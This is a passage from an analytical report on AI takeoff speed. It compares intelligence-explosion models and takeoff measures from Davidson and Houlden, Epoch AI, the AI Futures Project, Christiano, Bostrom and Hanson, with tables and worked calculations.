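The totals mix different starting points. The software figure starts from a future AI, while the others start from the chips and energy use of 2025. Any hardware progress before AI fully automates research will therefore leave less room for progress afterwards than the table suggests.

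Adding the figures also assumes that software has the same room to improve on any hardware, but some algorithms help only in large training runs. Davidson gives the example of mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each input. With his invented numbers, it improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in one of 10^25. If computing power stopped growing, researchers could not get the gains that need more of it, so software might stop improving sooner.

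### What more effective compute would buy

Twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute matter only if companies can turn them into better AI. Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling will improve AI as much as it has in recent years. They cite a guess by Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase, half of those 12 orders of magnitude, might provide 1,000 times as many AI systems, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. If so, a workforce of 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, thinking 30 times as fast as people, would become 30 million thinking 120 times as fast. Each would surpass a top expert by about three times as much as a top expert surpasses a median one.

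Each doubling might bring smaller gains in future, because companies may have to spend much of their compute on creating training data. A reader of the paper argued that recent progress had used up the existing stock of internet text, and that AI researchers could not find another. Davidson agreed that the treatment of data was one of the model's biggest weaknesses. But he noted that the internet is a poor source of training data for many practical tasks, so abundant AI labour might produce better data. New types of AI model could also gain more from each doubling than current ones.

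Some parts of AI development are already close to their limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on chips. If kernels are 50% efficient, they can improve only twofold. AI that was especially good at improving such parts would speed up progress for a while, but progress would stall unless the remaining parts improved too. Other gains are available only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* mentions two that researchers have already used: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between data and model size.

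Models' ability to predict text shows no sign of a plateau yet. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as in 2022–2025. Loss can't keep falling this fast for long. At that rate, it would fall from about 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics, to zero in five years. Zero loss would mean perfect prediction, which is impossible for real code, so the floor must be higher.

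Nobody knows how much further progress could go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges the unknown perplexity floor as one difficulty. Later stages of training could make models more capable even after pre-training reaches that floor.

### The case for an early stop

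Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would come close to a physical limit. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that AI research needs experimental data as well as ideas. If it needed only researchers' effort, they would consider a software explosion about as likely as not. But with an elasticity of 0.7, which they take from American manufacturing, the explosion would stop before software had improved tenfold.

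They also point out that, among the kinds of software they have studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but not that they are irreplaceable. They add that programming tools and laboratory equipment have already automated large parts of research but have changed its pace only modestly.

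Davidson was unsure how they got the figure of less than one order of magnitude, but his model with Houlden can produce it. Davidson and Houlden did not make the following calculation themselves. On the median values, progress accelerates only while labour's share of the research input is above β/λ, which is 42%. With an elasticity of 1, the share stays at 50%. With a lower elasticity, it falls as AI labour becomes abundant and compute becomes the scarce input. The table shows how much labour can grow from its current level before acceleration ends, ignoring any ceiling on software.

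| Elasticity of substitution | If r starts at 1.2 | If r starts at 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 2.3-fold | about 100-fold |
| 0.83 | 5.4-fold | about 9,000-fold |
| 1 | no end | no end |

AI labour grows in step with software in this model, so acceleration in the table's top left case ends after about a third of an order of magnitude of software progress. Even with an elasticity of 0.83, the low end of Davidson's preferred range, acceleration ends before software improves by one order of magnitude unless returns are well above the median. The table may exaggerate the problem, because Davidson and Houlden had already lowered r to account for fixed compute.

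Progress can continue after it stops accelerating, however. An elasticity of 0.71 caps the pace of software progress at about six times today's. If each tenfold improvement makes further ones 1.8 times as hard to find, progress could stay faster than today's until software had improved about a thousandfold. It would then continue more slowly than today, with the physical limit still far away.

Davidson doubts that manufacturing is a good guide to AI research, and he also argues that the formula must fail at the extreme. With unlimited AI workers, a company could have them do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so labour could in principle replace compute altogether. Another commenter imagined an AI company with its present staff but only an abacus for computing. The formula implies that giving this company all of today's chips would make its progress only a few times faster, which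 is absurd. Both examples show that the formula can't hold over an enormous range, but they don't show where it starts to fail.

Erdil and Barnett concede that their evidence is poor and that the elasticity in AI research could be 1 or more. Whitfill and Wu later tried to measure it and got contradictory answers. Davidson thinks limited compute could well stop a software explosion after a few orders of magnitude of progress. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. He finds it hard to tell whether he and Epoch AI disagree about the outcome.

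## How the five factors affect one another

Forethought asks its five questions separately, but the answers depend on one another. For example, if the plateau is far away, progress has more time to accelerate and can reach a higher peak. Davidson and Houlden's simulation of software progress shows several of these connections by taking some of the factors as inputs and calculating the rest.

### What goes in and what comes out

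The simulation starts when ASARA, the AI that fully automates research, comes into use. It advances one software doubling at a time, and two rules govern each step:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

next r = current r − (starting r / N)

N is the number of doublings between ASARA and the ceiling, where software stops improving. Because r falls by the same amount with each doubling, it reaches zero at the ceiling.

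A user supplies four numbers: the initial speed-up, the starting value of r, the distance to the ceiling, and p, which controls how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. The initial speed-up sets the first doubling time. Davidson and Houlden assume software had been doubling every three months, so an eightfold speed-up shortens the first doubling time to 3/8 of a month, or about 11 days.

The three-month figure is an estimate. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. Davidson and Houlden shorten this to six months to include improvements made after a model's main training. They then halve that to three because more efficient training also produces more capable models, which they consider more valuable than extra copies of the old ones.

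Initial speed-up, acceleration (through r and p) and plateau are therefore inputs. Peak growth rate is a result, given by the shortest doubling time in the run. The basic version leaves out suddenness because it does not cover the period before ASARA.

The initial speed-up has the simplest effect. Doubling it halves every doubling time, so the whole explosion takes half as long and its peak growth rate is twice as high. The effects of r and the ceiling are harder to separate, because the distance to the ceiling determines how fast r falls.

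### Two trajectories with constant returns

It helps to hold r constant at first and ignore the ceiling. Suppose p is 0.3 and the first doubling takes 0.375 months. If r is 2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.15), or 0.90, times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, each takes 2^0.129, or 1.09, times as long. (These worked trajectories apply Davidson and Houlden's rule but are not in their paper.)

| | r = 2 | r = 0.7 |
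|---|---|---|
| First three doublings | 31 days | 37 days |
| First ten doublings | 2.5 months | 5.8 months |
| Next ten doublings | 0.9 months | 14 months |
| Doubling time after twenty doublings | 1.4 days | 2.2 months |

Both trajectories begin with the same eightfold speed-up, and after three doublings they are less than a week apart, so an observer would struggle to distinguish them. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as good, and the slower trajectory takes a little over twice as long to get there. It takes six times as long to make software a million times as good.

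If r stayed at 2 indefinitely, the doubling times would add up to 3.8 months and software would become infinite. The falling r prevents this. It also means the ceiling affects progress from the first step, long before software gets near it.

### Where the peak comes from

When r falls, progress accelerates until r reaches 1 and slows down afterwards. If r starts below 1, progress is fastest on the first day, and the peak is simply the initial speed-up. If r starts above 1, a formula gives the approximate height of the peak:

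log₂(peak pace / initial pace) ≈ p × N × (1 − 1/r − ln(r)/r)

Here r is the starting value. The part with 1 − 1/r is the gain from a growing AI workforce up to the peak, and the part with the logarithm is the loss from ideas becoming harder to find. Davidson and Houlden do not give this formula, which comes from replacing the simulation's separate steps with a smooth curve.

The stated median distance to the ceiling is 11 years of progress at the recent pace. At four doublings per year, the conversion given in a footnote, N is 44. The table uses N = 44 and N = 88, with p = 0.3.

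| Starting r | Share of the distance covered at the peak | Peak relative to initial pace, N = 44 | Peak relative to initial pace, N = 88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.14 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 50% | 4 times | 17 times |
| 3.6 | 72% | 29 times | about 800 times |

(Going through the 44 doublings one by one gives slightly higher peaks: 1.16, 4.3 and 31 times.)

At the median r of 1.2, software progress becomes 8 times as fast when ASARA arrives and peaks at only about 9 times the old pace, or 10 with the larger N. If r starts at 3.6, acceleration contributes far more than the initial speed-up.

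This report includes 88 because the published results don't fit the footnote. Software supplied only half of past AI progress, so producing ten years of overall progress from software alone takes 20 years of software progress. At four doublings a year, that is 80 doublings. But the most distant ceiling in the simulation, 16 years away, would allow only 64, so no run could produce ten years of progress, yet 18% of the runs do so within one year. Counting eight doublings for each year of distance to the ceiling would remove the conflict. It would also fit the way Davidson and Houlden count software, in which one doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings of software.

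The choice of N makes little difference at the median but a very large one at the top of the range. With an eightfold initial speed-up and an r of 3.6, software would double every nine hours at the peak if N is 44, and every 20 minutes if N is 88. No company could train new models that fast. The simulation sets no minimum generation time, so its highest peaks are probably much too high.

### How often the simulation produces very fast progress

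Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with randomly drawn inputs:

| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Starting r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Every distance within the range is equally likely. For the other inputs, every doubling within the range is equally likely.

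They conclude that software alone would probably (about 60%) compress at least three years of overall AI progress into one year, but is much less likely (about 20%) to compress ten years into one. They ask readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

To see how much of this comes from the feedback loop, suppose that progress jumped when ASARA arrived and then stayed at that pace. Fitting three years of progress into one would then require an initial speed-up of 6, and the input range gives a 60% chance that the speed-up is at least that large. This calculation is not Davidson and Houlden's, but the last column applies it to their other results.

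| Progress | Simulation | Constant pace after the initial speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 3 years within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years within 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 10 years within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The best-known result, three years of progress in one year, therefore follows almost entirely from the assumption about the initial speed-up. Acceleration matters for the shorter periods. It roughly doubles the chance of three years in four months, and it accounts for every run with ten years in four months, which would otherwise need a 60-fold initial speed-up. The close match for ten years in one year is partly a coincidence, because the ceiling and falling returns rule out some runs with a large initial speed-up, while acceleration adds others that started more slowly.

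Thirty years of progress in one year would require either a ceiling 30 orders of magnitude away or a new kind of AI that improved greatly without much more effective compute. Davidson and Houlden calculate that the median forecast behind *AI 2027* amounts to about ten years of progress in 13 months. They put the chance of an even faster explosion at roughly 20%.

Davidson and Houlden draw p and r independently, although both depend on how much extra labour helps. If p is high and r stays the same, the model must assume that ideas get harder to find more quickly, an implication they accept. They estimate r by comparing the growth of research inputs with the growth of outputs. This comparison gives r but not its components, so a higher p should raise their estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find and leave r unchanged.

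A larger weakness is that the simulation represents AI as a single number that improves smoothly. It leaves out sudden breakthroughs and early dead ends, so Davidson and Houlden think it underestimates the chances of very large and very small explosions. The simulation also has no separate input for data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that once AI surpasses the human experts who now supply its data, it will have to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion but not stop it. The closest equivalent in the simulation would be a lower r.

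### Retraining and sudden automation

One variant of the simulation accounts for retraining, which uses up one software doubling each time the pace of progress doubles. The variant replaces the original exponent, x = p × (1/r − 1), with x / (1 + |x|), which is always closer to zero. Retraining therefore weakens acceleration, but it also weakens deceleration, since a company whose progress is slowing can let its training runs get longer again. The effect is largest when the acceleration or deceleration is extreme. For example, if one software doubling would double the pace without retraining, two are needed with it.

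With the constant values of r used earlier, the first ten doublings take 2.6 months instead of 2.5 if r is 2, and 5.5 months instead of 5.8 if r is 0.7. The effects nearly cancel out across the whole simulation. The chance of three years of progress in one year is 57% with retraining and 56% without it, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year is 19% with it and 17% without. Differences this small may be due to chance, because the comparison without retraining is a point below the main results.

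This variant assumes that training times shorten gradually as progress speeds up. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also considers the case where full automation arrives before companies have prepared for it. In a simple spreadsheet model of this case, software progress is already about ten times as fast as today, but training a leading AI model still takes 100 days. The table gives the time until software becomes infinite in the spreadsheet model. In practice, this would be the time until some other limit took over.

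| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

A sudden transition can lead to a slower explosion, because companies enter it with long training runs. The spreadsheet leaves out improvements such as better prompts and tools, which need no retraining and could allow much faster progress.

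### Long transitions and later jumps

A longer transition gives weaker AI more time to use up the easy improvements. Davidson and Houlden think, for example, that if ASARA could speed up software progress 30-fold, earlier systems might already have sped it up tenfold, leaving software closer to its ceiling and r lower.

Their second variant, the gradual boost, includes this earlier period. AI starts by making software progress 10% faster, and this speed-up grows steadily over five years, roughly as long as they expect computing power to keep growing rapidly. The final speed-up falls in the same range of 2 to 32 times. Because the simulation now begins earlier, they raise the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and the distance to the ceiling from 11 years of progress to 14.

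In the gradual-automation variant, the chance of three years of progress in one year is 59%, close to the main result. The chance of ten years rises to 32%, and the chance of ten years within four months doubles to 24%. Davidson and Houlden attribute the increase to more favourable inputs. The variant also counts progress that the basic version leaves out, so the results do not show that gradual automation leads to larger explosions.

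To illustrate the trade-off with the same inputs, suppose ASARA arrived abruptly, with r at 1.7 and 14 years of progress still available. By the peak formula, at four doublings a year, the pace would roughly triple after the initial speed-up. If weaker AI had already made three years' worth of that progress, ASARA would start with an r of 1.2, and the pace would rise by only 14%. Both cases include those three years' worth of progress, but in the second it comes before full automation instead of after it.

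A long wait for automation could also have the opposite effect, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the 33-parameter forecast that Kwa simplified, early automation generally goes with a fast takeoff. In 17% of all its simulations, AI's improving research taste would be enough to make each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed take at most about 70% as long as the last. The figure is 35% among simulations in which superhuman coders arrive in 2027.

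Part of this link is an assumption, because the modellers specified that AI that improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly at research taste. Other parameters strengthen the effect of automation both before and after AI takes over coding, so they make that happen sooner and speed up what follows.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, doubts that later automation means a slower takeoff. By then, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of computing power, and the first methods that work may use it very inefficiently. Fixing that inefficiency could produce an extremely fast takeoff. The effect of a delay therefore depends on its cause. If AI has been improving steadily, it will have used up many of the easy gains, but if one missing ability has held it back while chips accumulated, the jump in capability could be larger.

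The AI Futures Project also criticises Davidson and Houlden's starting conditions for the gradual boost. Its own model starts at partial automation and includes growing computing power throughout, so r and the ceiling do not have to be adjusted by hand.

### When the speed of automation affects acceleration

Forethought treats acceleration as a question about the period after the transition. But AI's share of research could approach 100% without ever reaching it, and the speed of automation would then help determine whether progress accelerates.

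*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models the case where people always do some share of the tasks, computing power and the number of researchers are fixed, and every task is needed. Better AI can do more kinds of task and supply more labour from the same chips. If AI becomes more efficient but learns new tasks too slowly, the remaining human work slows research. If it learns new tasks quickly but becomes more efficient too slowly, the company has to spread too little AI labour over too many tasks.

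Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to both learning new tasks and improving efficiency are above 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for new tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both are very uncertain, and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of simulations, so on these estimates automation is probably fast enough, and making it faster would not produce lasting acceleration. However, the estimate for new tasks relies on METR's time horizon, and would be too high if AI learns to do the measured tasks faster than the rest of research.

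Research can speed up enormously even if the transition is gradual and software's percentage growth rate falls. In Kwa's model for METR, AI's share of research tasks never reaches 100%, and software improves more slowly than exponentially. Yet by 2035, research output has risen 300- to 3,000-fold in most simulations, and software has become at least a thousand times as efficient.

Acceleration could also begin before the transition is over. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. They find signs that this figure is rising, but it could fall again if people, data or experiments became a bottleneck, so passing the threshold might produce only a temporary spurt.

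### Why the factors move together across loops

Some features of a feedback loop affect several factors at once. For example, software research happens entirely on computers, so it is quick to automate and AI labour can have an effect soon afterwards. Forethought notes that leading AI companies had only a few hundred people working on software research in early 2025. AI could replace them with the equivalent of millions without any new factories being built. Suddenness and initial speed-up are therefore likely to be greatest for software and smallest for chip production.

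The likelihood of acceleration runs in the opposite direction. The table combines Forethought's estimates for each loop, all of them rough:

| Loop | Suddenness | Initial speed-up | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room to improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Highest | 2 to 20 times | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Middle | 2 to 14 times, from chip design | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
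| Chip production | Lowest | Probably the smallest | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude on Earth, 9 more with the sun's whole output |

The feedback loop that starts most abruptly is also the most likely to slow down again. Chip production starts most slowly but is the most likely to keep accelerating, so a slow start would be poor evidence that it will remain slow.

The loops also affect one another. A fast software loop could make the hardware transitions more sudden. Faster hardware growth could allow software improvements that were impossible with fewer chips, raising the limit on software improvement that is fixed in the software simulation.

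Davidson and colleagues expect an explosion that needs both the software loop and the chip technology loop to be less sudden than one driven by software alone, even though adding the chip technology loop to the software loop can only make progress faster and more sudden. If an explosion needs better chips, the software loop must have been too weak to cause one alone, so there was no earlier surge of AI ability to speed up chip research.

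The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how much hardware progress could speed up a takeoff when software progress is too slow. Eli Lifland's version of the model gives a 43% chance that AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence in under three years. His overall estimate is 60%, largely because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. For a takeoff in under one year, he raises the probability only from 26% to 30%, because hardware progress takes longer to have an effect.

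### Gradual, bumpy and rapid scenarios

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which the loops could combine. They consider each fairly plausible and give no probabilities.

In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology cannot sustain acceleration, even together. An explosion can begin only once AI and robots also produce the chips. It starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 because factories take years to build, then accelerates until AI doubles every few months or faster.

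The bumpy scenario begins with a rapid software explosion that slows after about three orders of magnitude. Improvements in chip technology and chip production later become the main source of progress. These are fairly slow at first, so there is a lull, but they eventually become extremely fast too.

In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. AI becomes capable enough to cut the delays in designing and making chips, so the hardware loops are running fast before software progress slows noticeably.

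| Factor | Gradual | Bumpy | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suddenness | Low | High for software, lower for hardware | High for all loops |
| Initial speed-up | Little or none | Large for software, small for hardware | Large for all loops |
| Acceleration | Only once all three loops run | Early, then interrupted, then renewed | Continues from software into hardware |
| Peak growth rate | Very high, but late | An early peak and a later one | Very high, and early |
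| Plateau | High, set by all three loops | Software levels off early, then hardware raises the limit | High, with a distant software ceiling |

(The division into five factors follows from the descriptions; Davidson and colleagues do not score the scenarios this way.)

All three scenarios could end at a similar level, because all three loops eventually run in each of them. They differ mainly in when the fast growth comes. In the gradual scenario, and possibly the bumpy one, significantly superhuman AI arrives only after long delays and a large industrial expansion. Davidson and colleagues think strategists have neglected this possibility.

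Davidson and Houlden's simulation can help compare the scenarios only until hardware starts to matter. Its median case resembles the beginning of the bumpy scenario, with a large initial speed-up, a little acceleration, then a slowdown well before the ceiling. The rapid scenario needs about six years' worth of progress from software within months. In the simulation, the chance of at least three years' worth of progress in one year is 57%, and the chance of at least ten years' worth is 18%, so the chance of six must lie between them. The gradual scenario is harder to compare with the simulation, because even the smallest initial speed-up in the simulation doubles the pace of software progress. With computing power fixed, that is just enough to match the old pace of AI progress as a whole.

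## Why a single figure for takeoff speed misleads

People usually describe a takeoff with one number or one word, but the five factors can combine in many ways. The best-known measures are the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, a test based on the growth of world output, and how many years' worth of progress happen in a single year.

### Bostrom's measure: time to superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff speed by how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. He called a takeoff slow if this takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, as the economist Robin Hanson noted in a review on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

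The meaning of such a duration depends on when AI takes over its own improvement, so the same two-year figure could describe very different takeoffs. Bostrom called that point the crossover and kept it separate from human level, which he defined as the ability of a representative adult with today's tools. AI might do most AI research while it is still worse than an ordinary adult at other work, in which case much of the acceleration would happen before it reached human level, where Bostrom started measuring. Or AI might reach human level in general while people still led the research, and the measured time would then include a period of human-driven progress.

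The categories are also wide. Two months and nine years both count as moderate, so the measure can't separate most current forecasts.

*Redefining Fast Takeoff* argues against measuring takeoff speed in calendar time. If researchers reached human-level AI by simulating human minds that kept their human values, people could remain in control of a takeoff lasting only days, because the simulated people would do years of work in that time. The essay therefore proposes measuring how much useful safety work people can do between human-level AI and superintelligence. A reader replied that this is hard to forecast, because nobody knows how much work is needed or how productive people would be in a crisis.

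### Christiano's measure: world output

In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) proposes a test that doesn't require a definition of human-level AI. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling starts, and fast otherwise.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks someone will probably build a slightly worse version of very powerful AI first, and that version would already transform the world. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he attributes most of the disagreement to what people expect to happen before powerful general AI exists. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

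We can apply the test to history by checking whether output ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) found only two apparent cases, both long before the Industrial Revolution, which was slow by this standard. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, but records for that period are sparse.

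The test can give a surprising answer even when AI's output grows at a constant rate. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides world output into what AI produces and what people produce. AI's output may grow quickly for years and still be too small to affect the total. In a reply to the essay, a reader calculates that the result depends on whether AI's output grows more than about threefold a year. The table extends this calculation, assuming the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year.

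| Annual growth of AI's output | AI's share of the economy when the first one-year doubling starts | Growth of world output over the four years before | Takeoff by Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 66% | 3.1-fold | Slow |
| 3-fold | 49% | 2.2-fold | Slow |
| 4-fold | 33% | 1.7-fold | Fast |
| 10-fold | 11% | 1.3-fold | Fast |

AI's growth rate is constant in every row, so none of these takeoffs involves a jump or acceleration in AI itself. The test also ignores everything after the first one-year doubling. World output could then level off or start doubling every month, and the label would stay the same.

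In December 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. If that growth continued, and if revenue kept pace with AI's share of output, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test even without a technical breakthrough. But revenue trends change often, and no earlier technology industry has kept growing this fast until it made up most of the economy.

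### Years of progress in one year

Davidson and Houlden's best-known result, a roughly 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, uses the third measure. In this invented example, two curves get the same score. Each number is the amount of progress in years at the old pace.

| Year | Sudden curve: progress that year | Sudden curve: total | Gradual curve: progress that year | Gradual curve: total |
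|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 6 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 13 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 16 |
| 8 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 19 |

Both curves peak at three years of progress in one year, and both first do so in year 5. On the sudden curve, progress stays at its old pace for the first nine months of that year. AI then takes over the research, and the last three months bring 2.25 years of progress, nine times the old pace, before progress stops. On the gradual curve, the pace never exceeds three times the old one, and anyone measuring it would notice the change in year 2. If effective compute grows tenfold with each year of progress, the sudden curve ends 7 orders of magnitude above its starting point, while the gradual curve ends 19 orders of magnitude above.

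The score also depends on what counts as a year of progress. In the forecast behind *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need, without AI's help, to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. Their central estimates for the three steps were roughly 4, 19 and 95 years, or 118 in total, and they expected AI to take about 13 months. Davidson and Houlden measure against the recent pace of progress instead, and count the same 13 months as about ten years of progress.

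### How "slow" came to mean "early"

Christiano used "slow takeoff" to mean that change would be continuous, but according to *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, many people take it to mean that powerful AI is a long way off. Continuous change might well bring powerful AI sooner, because companies would be using AI to improve AI all along instead of only near the end.

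Readers of that essay disagreed about what counts as a slow takeoff. One said that some people call anything over ten years slow, while others call even six months slow. Another recalled that Christiano had described his slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 100 times as fast. If the Industrial Revolution lasted 150 years, such a takeoff would last 18 months, though a third reader thought Christiano meant more like five to ten years.

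A takeoff can also be continuous, short and late. One reader imagined that superintelligence takes 10^34 operations to train and that the first AI to transform the economy takes 3 × 10^33. Reaching either figure might take decades, but a company that reached the lower figure could reach the higher a year later just by continuing to build data centres.

Hanson's position shows how little "slow" and "fast" convey. He is well known for rejecting the idea that a single project, with a tiny share of the world's resources, could go within weeks from being weaker than one person to taking over the world. He argues that intelligence consists of many separate skills that must each be improved separately, so a small project would have to improve thousands of them faster than everyone else in the world combined. He compares the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry is coming and picturing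 a blacksmith who forges it alone, then waves it about in the town square.

But Hanson expects the economy as a whole to change enormously. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he points out that output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and now doubles about every 15 years, a 60-fold speed-up. The move from hunting to farming had brought a speed-up of about 250-fold. If machines that can do most human mental work caused another speed-up of that size, he writes, world output would double in a week to a month. (Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 actually gives about three weeks and three months.)

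Hanson thought that annual doubling might begin within three years of the first noticeable change in growth. That leaves little time for a complete four-year doubling first, so his forecast might count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though he is known for arguing against sudden takeoff. He also put human-level AI at least a century away, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. No single word describes his forecast, which combines a late start, a transition lasting several years and an extremely high peak growth rate.

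### The AI Futures Model's three stages

The AI Futures Project's model, which replaced the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, divides the path to superintelligence into three stages and uses the same equations for all three.

Stage 1 ends with an automated coder, an AI system that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The model starts from the trend in METR's time horizon and a guess about how long that horizon must be for coding to be fully automated. It then adjusts for slower growth in chips and staff, AI's own help with research, and the possibility that each doubling is easier than the last.

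Stage 2 ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which has the research taste of the best human researcher and makes human researchers obsolete. How long the stage lasts depends on three things: how much research speeds up once coding is automated, given that it still has to wait for experiments, how good AI's research taste is at that point, and how quickly that taste improves.

Stage 3 is the intelligence explosion, in which AI reaches superintelligence, defined in the model as outperforming the best people by twice as much as they outperform the median professional at virtually every cognitive task. Progress then levels off near the limits of intelligence. In some simulations, AI goes from superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, progress stalls until more chips are available.

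The outcome of stage 3 depends mostly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In the median case it doesn't, so if better taste were the only source of improvement, each doubling of AI's boost to research speed would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations.

The usual headline figure, the time from automated coder to superintelligence, covers stages 2 and 3 together. Two years could mean 21 months of slowly improving research taste followed by a three-month explosion, or a short stage 2 followed by a long explosion. People would have far more time to react to the explosion in the second case.

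### Four forecasts, factor by factor

The best-known figure in this field is the date in the title of *AI 2027*, which readers often misread. The scenario describes an unusually fast future, and one of its writers suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. By publication, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028, and his colleagues' medians were later. In a 2026 AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the title led many people to focus on the exact year more than the team had expected.

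Dates are also a poor guide to durations. In the interview, Lifland gives a median of 2032 for the automated coder and about 2036 for superintelligence. Subtracting one from the other gives four years, but his median for the time between them is only two, with a 20% chance of ten years or more. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are three equally likely futures:

| Future | Automated coder | Time between | Superintelligence |
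|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2028 | 1 year | 2029 |
| Second | 2032 | 8 years | 2040 |
| Third | 2036 | 1 year | 2037 |

The median dates are 2032 and 2037, five years apart, but the median time between them is one year.

Sceptics often use a different kind of headline figure. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu debate whether AI will cause explosive economic growth. This means growth of at least ten times the past century's average rate, sustained for at least a decade. Besiroglu gives this a 65% chance if AI automates most human tasks. Clancy thinks growth will very likely pick up but gives explosive growth a 10% to 20% chance.

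The table breaks down Clancy's forecast and three others by the five factors. An empty cell means the forecast has no headline figure for that factor.

| | *AI 2027* forecast | AI Futures Model, with 2026 updates | Davidson and Houlden | Clancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | About 1 year from superhuman coder to superintelligence | About 2 years from automated coder to superintelligence (Lifland) | About 60% chance of 3 years of progress in one | 10% to 20% chance of explosive growth |
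| Suddenness | About 4 months from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | About 15 months from automated coder to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything (Lifland) | | |
| Initial speed-up | 5 times with a superhuman coder, 25 times with a superhuman AI researcher | Smaller than in *AI 2027* before coding is fully automated | 8 times for software, range 2 to 32 | |
| Acceleration: length of each doubling of AI's boost, compared with the last | 0.7 | 1.2, from better taste alone | 0.89 | |
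| Peak growth rate | 2,000 times the pace of people without AI | | About 9 times the old pace of software progress, in the median case | Probably less than ten times past economic growth |
| Plateau | | The limits of intelligence | 6 to 16 years of progress away | |

Davidson and Houlden don't publish the figure of 0.89, but it follows from their growth law. AI's boost to research speed doubles after 1/p doublings of software, and each software doubling multiplies the next doubling time by 2^(p × (1/r − 1)). Over 1/p doublings, p cancels out:

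length of each doubling of the boost ÷ length of the last = 2^(1/r − 1)

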